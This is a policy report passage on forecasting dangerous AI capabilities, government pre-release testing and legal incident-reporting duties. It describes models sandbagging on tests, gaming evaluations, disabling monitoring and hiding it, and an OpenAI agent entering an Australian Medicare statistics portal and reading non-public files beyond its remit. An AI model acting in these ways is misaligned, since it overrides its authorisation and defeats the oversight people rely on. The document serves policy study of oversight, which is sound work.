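Checkpoints show what the model itself can already do, so they involve less guesswork than trends. But a low score does not necessarily mean that an ability is far off, because a skill can appear all at once while the model's loss falls smoothly. Researchers have therefore begun to look inside models for earlier signals. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicted when models in training would form "induction heads", internal mechanisms that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text, and gave a range of error for each prediction. To measure how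 often their method raised a false alarm, the researchers deliberately prevented some models from acquiring the ability. The method also passed a blind test that they had registered in advance.

This is good evidence that there are warning signs before some abilities appear. But continuing a pattern is a very simple ability, and finding an unknown flaw in an operating system presumably uses many mechanisms at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that abilities generally emerge at similar stages across training runs, though some runs differ substantially.

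Checkpoint results also go out of date, as UK AISI found when it tested two versions of Mythos Preview. A report to government should therefore specify the checkpoint and how much training remains.

### Precursor skills and reporting triggers

Developers could also test for simpler skills that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose building a reporting system around these "precursory capabilities". They borrow the idea from nuclear safety, where engineers map the chain of events that could lead to an accident. A precursor in their sense is a "but for" skill, meaning that the dangerous ability is impossible without it. They give the example of a burglar, who cannot break into a vault without knowing how locks work, and cannot use that knowledge without being able to hold tools.

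They then arrange the precursors in zones, from basic skills to a red line, the level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their illustration is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with those its developers intended. In shortened form, the zones are:

| Zone | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reason about itself and about the fact that others can affect it |
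| 2 | Reason about who oversees it and how, and about pursuing its goals covertly |
| 3 | Reason that discovery would make its goals harder to achieve, and that it needs to undermine oversight |
| 4 | Achieve goals covertly, and lie about its abilities or goals during tests |
| 5 | Do this under strong oversight |
| 6 | Game evaluations without anyone noticing |

Suppose a developer tests a checkpoint in March and finds that it can work out exactly how the company monitors it, which is a zone 2 skill. Under the proposal, the developer reports this straight away to a government testing body such as UK AISI, even though the model has not deceived anyone. The testing body can then start preparing harder tests for zones 3 and 4. In May, a later checkpoint deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. This is a zone 4 skill, so the developer sends another report. The testing body protects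 this one more strictly, perhaps by classifying it, and shares it with partner institutes abroad if they can keep it secure. A developer that waited for zone 6 might never report anything, because a model that can game evaluations unnoticed would pass the test meant to catch it.

Pistillo and Stix contrast this with existing arrangements, under which companies often publish what a model can do only on the day of release. They think notice comes too late even under the European Union's rule, which allows up to two weeks to notify the Commission of a model with high-impact capabilities. Company safety policies list some early warning signs, but these differ between companies and are not always skills that the dangerous ability depends on.

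If a precursor is necessary for a dangerous ability, its absence is strong evidence that the ability is also absent, but its presence is much weaker evidence that the ability will follow. A burglar who can hold tools may never learn to pick a lock. Reports from the lower zones would therefore include many false alarms. Zone 1 looks close to useless as a trigger, because ordinary chatbots can already discuss themselves and the people who control them.

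It is also hard to know which skills an AI needs before it can reach a dangerous ability. People tend to list these skills by thinking about how a human would do the job, but UK AISI notes that, in its own tests, models struggle with some tasks that humans do quickly and have little trouble with others that humans find hard. A model might therefore reach a dangerous ability while still lacking a skill that seemed necessary for it.

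Pistillo considers further objections in his later paper. Experts may never agree on the list, and capabilities may change faster than anyone can revise it. An official international standard usually takes about three years to develop. Another objection is that it might be easier to sharpen the wording of existing policies, such as the "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons that OpenAI used as a threshold. Pistillo replies that experts could start with the parts they agree on, and that companies could settle a first version through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, before standards organisations take over. Only this quicker route looks realistic, because at a doubling time of 4.7 months, cyber time horizons would grow about 200-fold in three years.

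### Internal use and final evaluations

Employees who use a model before its release give it longer and messier work than most tests contain, so they may notice abilities that nobody had thought to test. Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks before its limited release. But a developer's staff are not typical users. Many write software, so they will learn a lot about how the model handles code but very little about whether it could help a novice grow a virus. Impressions from daily work are also harder to compare between models than test scores.

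Final evaluations come last and are the most specific. They can show that a particular version of a model completes a particular kind of attack, often only days or weeks before customers get it. Studies with human participants take much longer. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that studies of whether a model helps people cause harm can take months to plan, run and analyse, by which time newer models are out. It proposes to predict the result from ordinary benchmarks instead:

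harmful uplift ≈ β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + …

Uplift is how much better people do with the model than without it. Researchers would estimate the weights (the βs) from experiments on older models, then insert a new model's scores. They would use different benchmarks for biology and for hacking. This would cut the wait from months to the time it takes to run the benchmarks. However, a new model's scores may be higher than any in the older data, and the weights may not hold there. The laboratory trial also shows that a model can answer virology questions excellently without providing measurable uplift.

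Even a well-chosen evaluation can miss what a model can do if the model isn't given good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing time. Providing these to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation. UK AISI limits its models to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per hacking task so that it can compare results over time. It acknowledges that this understates what they can do, and a well-funded attacker would have no reason to keep to the limit. GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one of the six longest tasks within the limit, but solved it on every attempt without it. The institute allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attacks, and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

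Tests can also become too easy. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a skilled person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), so METR could put Mythos Preview's 50 per cent horizon only at "at least 16 hours". In late 2025 METR had already estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. METR's announcement, reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, said that the suite did not have enough long tasks to set a confident upper limit. For Claude Opus 4.6 the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

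METR doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or longer in January 2026, from 14 to 31, but within months the tasks were still too easy to measure the limits of the most capable models. Other testers have had the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) tested how well OpenAI's Astra answers without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on 4. Even a rough estimate of Astra's time horizon required adding ten made-up benchmarks with longer tasks.

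When a model reaches the ceiling of a test, the result is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. If officials have decided to act once a model can do eight-hour tasks, a result of "at least 16 hours" is enough for them to act on. But without an upper limit, they cannot tell how fast models are improving or when models will reach the next threshold. Some models also recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently, so a reassuring result deserves less trust than an alarming one.

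### What nobody could foresee, and what nobody passed on

Much of what surprised officials in 2026 was broadly foreseeable. Anyone who followed the trends in late 2025 could have expected far stronger hacking models within two or three years. But no trend predicted the size of the April jump, and developers learned of it only by testing their models, as OpenAI later did with Astra. Officials can prepare for such surprises only by deciding in advance what to do if a capability comes early.

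The virology result was different because testing could have replaced forecasting. Most experts were predicting a date after 2030 when the relevant model was months away. Regularly testing the best models would have corrected their forecasts sooner than another survey would.

In other cases, some people already had the information and others did not, so better forecasting would not have shortened the delay. US officials learned of Mythos Preview some weeks after Anthropic's internal review. UK AISI calculated its 4.7-month doubling time in February and published it in May. Others in the British government may well have heard earlier, but a bank or foreign ministry that relied on published figures had to wait three months to learn that the estimate had almost halved.

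Officials can also predict when a capability will reach open-weight models better than they can predict when it will first appear, because open-weight models tend to follow closed ones. UK AISI found that the best open-weight model for hacking at the time of testing, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In previous internal tests the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the shorter gap holds, an open-weight model with the skills that Mythos Preview showed in April would arrive between August and November 2026. It could take longer, since Mythos Preview's improvement over earlier models was unusually large and the estimate rests on one open-weight model. Even so, officials get few other warnings that include both a specific skill and a rough date.

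## Testing by government before release

A government can test an unreleased model itself if the developer agrees to provide access. The main American and British testers, CAISI and UK AISI, depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. Even a good test gives officials little warning if access starts late or the testing body does not share the results.

### How a test runs

The developer and the government first sign an agreement on what testers may do with a model and how they must protect it, often well before the model exists. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 lists subjects that US agreements should cover, including confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, nondisclosure and the risk that a government insider leaks or steals the model.

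The developer then gives testers access to the model, often to a version with safeguards reduced or removed. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests and also run separate programs, called classifiers, that monitor conversations and block some of them. With both safeguards off, testers learn what someone could get from the model after stealing it or finding a jailbreak.

Governments rarely publish the dates of their tests, but *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) gives a full timetable for a private evaluator's biological testing of an OpenAI model. A government test has to fit the same stages into the same few weeks.

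| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 30 October | It gave OpenAI preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplied updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivered its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI released the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio published a summary and its full technical report |

SecureBio tested several versions of the same model, including one without biological safeguards. The model scored about 61 per cent on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with 21.6 per cent for human experts. Its score was only about three points higher than that of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and it did worse than Astra on two other biology tests. An official who asked only about capabilities would have heard that little had changed.

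The more important finding concerned a task in which the model is asked to get dangerous genetic sequences past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. With the classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 per cent. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every time. Versions with full safeguards had always refused, so ordinary customers would have had no help with this task, but the model would rarely have refused anyone who got past the classifiers. SecureBio measured the improvement on the same task that had exposed the problem, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model handles other dangerous requests.

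Government testers can also draw on classified knowledge. In the United States, they do so through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the Commerce Department's centre set up in November 2024. It includes specialists from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others. A weapons scientist may recognise that a convincing answer would fail in practice, or that an unremarkable one contains the missing step. Commercial testers without a security clearance often cannot make that judgement.

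The findings then go back to the developer, which can retrain the model, tighten the safeguards or delay the release. They should also go to officials who can protect people outside the company. Developers need the exact prompts and responses to reproduce a problem, while a minister or agency head needs to know which systems are at risk, how soon, and how confident the testers are. Sharing with officials worked badly in Washington in the spring of 2026, where CISA waited until June for a model that CAISI was testing in April.

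Testers also lack settled methods for AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a news report from November, quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor on the problem. Older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. But an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to read the whole record of its actions. This takes time, which is scarce in the weeks before a release.

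### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after public release. Later that year, it worked with the British institute to test a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. That is a lot of work for a small office, but the total does not show how many tests came early enough to help anyone prepare.

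Under these agreements, the developer brings its models to the centre, so officials do not need to know which model to ask about. But a developer can decline to submit a model or submit it late. The agreements also do nothing to ensure that other agencies read the results. Before June 2026 no published American procedure set out which models the government should see, or when.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

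The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was meant to supply that procedure, at least for hacking. It gives the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to set up a testing scheme. It also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role in the testing scheme, through the director of its standards institute, and the order does not name CAISI.

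The agencies must first develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and choose a threshold. A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

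Secrecy prevents developers from training a model on the test questions. But outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible, and a developer can't tell from public information whether its model qualifies. The order therefore allows developers to ask the government about models still under development. A model that is weak at hacking but dangerous in biology would not qualify.

Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The government would therefore see the model before the banks and software companies that get early access. Some summaries differ from the order's wording and describe the period as ending at public release.

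The Mythos Preview case shows why it matters which release ends the government's access period. Suppose partner companies got the model on 17 March, before the announcement on 7 April. Under the order's wording, the government's access could have started as early as 15 February and would have ended on 17 March. If the period ended at public release instead, it would have run from 8 March to 7 April, and the government would have been testing alongside the partners for most of that time.

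In both versions 30 days is a maximum, and a developer can offer three days of access, or none, without breaking any rule. The order also provides for the government and developers to choose the trusted partners together. If the scheme had been running, this might have prevented the June dispute over which organisations had access to Mythos.

Officials cannot use the order's section on frontier models to impose mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, but they keep their powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. Officials could do something similar again, even to a developer that cooperates fully with the voluntary scheme.

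The 60 days ended on 1 August. The administration produced a framework that month but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore know the scheme mainly from the order, which leaves out how long access lasts in practice and what happens when testers find something alarming. Hospitals and banks also can't tell from it whether they are likely to qualify as trusted partners.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. It also recommends that the Commerce Department's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners.

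Publishing criteria would take little effort and would let a rural hospital see whether it could apply. Using outside assessors is a harder choice because they would take up part of a period that lasts 30 days at most, though the paper argues that the delay is manageable because the centres that would do the assessments already have secure facilities and suitable staff. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better placed to find technical errors than to challenge the department's priorities.

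Some members of Congress want to replace the voluntary scheme. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access before a model's first release and again after any substantial modification. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. It would last 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

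That last provision protects companies from endless delay, but an agency with too few testers would let models through because it ran out of time. The bill has gone to committee, and for now only the order's voluntary scheme exists.

### A small centre under pressure

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP. It has had no permanent director since Collin Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is also serving as acting director. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

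The centre has also stopped publishing its results. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed an account from several people familiar with the matter, who said the administration had told the centre to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August, and AP found in November that the reports had not resumed.

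A public report can give success rates while leaving out details that would help an attacker. Without public reports, the findings reach only the officials and companies the government shares them with. State governments, small utilities and most foreign governments have to rely on what the developer chooses to publish. Outside researchers also cannot check whether a test was too easy or whether testers gave the model poor instructions.

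The centre's place in government is changing too. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre.

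In November, two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts come from unnamed sources, and they agree on the direction of the change but differ on how formal it is. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had publicly explained the arrangement when the reports appeared.

Supporters think the change could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. It could also shorten the route from a test result to a decision, which was too long in the spring. Critics told AP that political staff might alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but published reports would make such changes easier to detect, and without them the critics' worry is harder to dismiss.

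Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology organisation, asked AP what government testing is for if the largest companies set up their own evaluations and hire outside firms. Government testing is useful partly because developers can limit what those firms see, or stop using them. Gottheimer adds that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The government's own centre also has limited capacity, which makes the case for government testing less convincing.

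### The British institute

The United Kingdom set up UK AISI in 2023 as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no legal power to demand a model, but developers have given it early access for years. AP puts its annual budget at about $80 million. In October the government promised a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which does not give the period the money covers.

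The money pays for tests that a smaller body would struggle to build. UK AISI spent five months designing and building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in earlier simulations, the designers planted no route for an attacker to find, so a model had to discover its own. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

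GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its runs took a median of about 15 hours and cost a median of $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 runs that were not cut short by a technical fault, at a median cost of $429. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes UK AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models did original security research of a kind the institute had not seen before.

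Some features of the test made the task easier than a real attack. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the models' cyber safeguards were off. No human team was defending the network. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's admission that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. They had no passwords or internet connection, but they did not have to break in from outside. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a network once they have a foothold, but little evidence of how often they would get one.

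Even with early access, a large budget and years of data on hacking skills, the institute expected the test to last much longer than it did. Like METR, it now needs harder tasks, and the American scheme's classified benchmark may go out of date just as quickly.

The timing of the warning is less clear. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and UK AISI published its results on 1 December. *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, an article from the Turkish state broadcaster's TRT Haber, reports OpenAI's statement that the institute tested a pre-release version. The institute may still have finished testing after customers got the model. Prime Minister Andy Burnham received the findings before he spoke about the need for human control of AI on 30 November, but the public record doesn't show how long before.

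The National Cyber Security Centre, the British counterpart of CISA, responded to the result by warning that some business networks might now be at risk and that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, take old systems offline and rehearse their response to an attack. Peter Haigh, one of its senior technology officials, said that only the urgency was new. The advice is useful because a company can start following it without knowing anything about the model.

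British organisations may still have some time. OpenAI sells the models with safeguards that were switched off for UK AISI's tests, so ordinary customers shouldn't be able to use the full ability. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so if open-weight models still trail closed ones by four to seven months, one with similar skills would arrive between January and April 2027. A jailbreak or a theft could give people access sooner.

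### American tests first

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

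Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying that only a set of US organisations could use it. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. This was a clear break from the joint tests of 2024 and from the release of Fable 5. Anthropic said in June that both governments had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

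The request lasted only a few weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report from 11 October that the administration had reversed the request. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. UK AISI's work on GPT-6.2 Astra supports the report for OpenAI, since the institute evidently received a pre-release version with safeguards disabled, but it is not evidence about Anthropic's models.

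Starting tests two weeks later could take away most of a tester's chance to get a problem fixed before release, even if the tester still learned what the model could do. If a tester had worked at SecureBio's speed but started on 9 November instead of 26 October, its preliminary findings would have reached OpenAI on 13 November. The corrected version would have come on 20 November, three days after the model went on sale, and the final report a week after that.

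Allied governments would also have less time to prepare their hospitals, banks and ministries, and the British cyber centre would have no test results on which to base its advice. Countries without a large testing institute would lose information too, because they can read UK AISI's published results, while CAISI no longer publishes any.

The American case for testing first has some merit. Each additional copy of a model without safeguards is one more that someone could steal, and a government is entitled to protect its own networks. But the developer's other early users still have the model while an ally waits, and an attack on a British bank or a shared supplier can spread to American companies. Testing in parallel under strict security would address the theft risk without shortening the notice an ally gets before release. It would also give the US government a second set of results, from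 an institute with eight times the budget of the American one.

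## Legal duties to report models and incidents

A developer in a voluntary testing scheme can submit a model late or not at all. A legal duty to report removes that choice. California and the European Union now have such duties, and duties in New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027. The United States also had a federal duty for about a year, which came closest to letting officials learn what a model could do before its release.

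### The lapsed federal duty

In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023). It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could perform very well at dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. A model counted even if its developer sold it with safeguards.

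Until the department wrote more detailed criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to report on three subjects "on an ongoing basis":

- training that was under way or planned, and how the company protected it;
- who held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
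- the results of safety tests, including any on biological weapons, software flaws or a model's ability to copy itself.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their location and total power. The threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations per second, so the shortest time in which a cluster at the limit could train a model at the limit was:

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

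Real training runs are slower because no cluster works at its theoretical maximum the whole time. But officials with a list of clusters would have known where the next large models could come from before training began.

The order still had gaps. It set no deadline for reporting a worrying test result. Until the government published testing guidance, a company had to report only the tests it had chosen to run. The order also required the department to propose a rule under which American cloud-computing companies would report foreign customers who trained large models on their servers. That rule could have revealed a Chinese developer renting American computers, but not one using its own.

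The order drew its legal authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Congress had not passed a reporting law for AI, so the next president could end the duty by revoking the order. President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. No federal duty has replaced it, though the Super Intelligence Force is to study mandatory notification.

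The order would probably have helped with Claude Mythos Preview. If it had still been in force and the model passed the compute threshold, the Commerce Department would have known about the training run before Anthropic's internal review in February 2026. Anthropic would also have had to hand over its test results on software flaws. But without a deadline, those results might not have arrived before the voluntary briefings in March.

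### Three state laws with one template

The first state law was *California SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

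- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

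A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control.

Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only kind of critical safety incident that does not require someone to be harmed. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft unless someone was hurt. This is a serious omission in a law meant to warn the government, because stolen weights can give a criminal a new capability long before the model is released.

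The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The office and the state attorney general may pass reports to the federal government, but must first consider any risk to trade secrets or security. The public cannot get the reports through California's open-records law.

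Two other duties can produce information before anything goes wrong. Large developers must send the office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model, and large developers must include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

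New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, reuses most of this text but requires faster incident reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed California's 15-day deadline. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators won a 72-hour deadline, which also applies when a company only reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

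Suppose engineers find strong evidence in the logs on a Monday that a model has disabled the company's monitoring and hidden the fact. They take two weeks to confirm it. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed it, and that the report is therefore due 29 days after that Monday. In New York, the report would be due that Thursday if the logs were enough for a reasonable belief that the incident had occurred.

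Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), the amendment that became the final law, reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Companies must summarize their internal risks every three months unless the office agrees to a different schedule. Large developers must also file a statement naming their owners and a contact for officials, and the office will publish a list of these companies. This partly solves the problem Kwon and Casper identified, that regulators must know which company to ask, but the list won't name unreleased models. The law also covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so it may miss an internal model kept entirely in another state.

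Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill's text before final passage, requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. They must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The Illinois Senate GOP's summary of the enacted law, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), confirms the deadline and both recipients. It is less clear when the reporting duty starts. The earlier text gives no later date than the law's general start on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as saying that the duty starts in 2028.

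Of the three states, only Illinois requires annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. Auditors will see unredacted company documents and could notice a missing risk summary. They will check whether the company follows the rules and its own safety framework, but they don't have to test what its models can do.

A law based on computing power will cover many more models over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. State offices will have to handle reports on many more models, though they have no track record of doing so.

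### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Companies plan their computing budgets well in advance, so this notice can arrive before training ends. But the developer only has to show that the model meets the criterion, and can do so by reporting the amount of computation, without any test results.

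The AI Office gets more detail through the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the European market. In some cases they can submit the full report up to 15 working days later if they provide an interim version first.

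The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets the deadlines. A signatory must report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

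Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can request documents and information from a developer, fine one that refuses or gives a misleading answer, and evaluate a model itself. Officials can therefore seek information without waiting for an incident, but they still need a reason to suspect that a particular company has something to show them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. It is therefore doubtful whether the Act applies to purely internal models, for which early warning matters most.

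The table puts the main duties side by side.

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Before or after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; owners of large clusters | Planned or current training, test results, ownership of a cluster | Commerce Department | "Ongoing", with no fixed date | Before release, sometimes before training |
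| California: incidents | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger, to a suitable authority | After |
| New York: incidents (from 2027) | Frontier developers | The same, or reasonable belief in one | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger, to a suitable authority | After |
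| Illinois: incidents (probably from 2027) | Frontier developers | Reasonable belief in a critical safety incident | Emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger, to a suitable authority | After |
| All three states: internal use | Large frontier developers | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same state offices; in Illinois, the emergency agency | Every three months, or another schedule | Can come before release |
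| All three states: transparency reports | Frontier developers | Release of a new or substantially modified model | The public | By release | At release or before |
| EU AI Act: notification | Developers of general-purpose models | Training passes 10²⁵ operations, or will | European Commission | Two weeks | Can come before release |
| EU Code: model report | Signatories | Placing a model on the market | AI Office | By release, with some extensions | Usually at release |
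| EU Code: serious incidents | Signatories | Serious incident involving the model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days | After |

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal AI agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare public health insurance scheme, and read both public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

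Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament on 23 November. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 am, still 18 June in California |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
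| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate, a national cyber agency, and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator learn of the breach |

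The prime minister's office therefore heard 92 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, in a retrospective review of "billions" of agent runs, and then at least 29 more to tell anyone in the Australian government. The government took the other nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office. The widely quoted figure of 84 days, given in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, counts from the Californian date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

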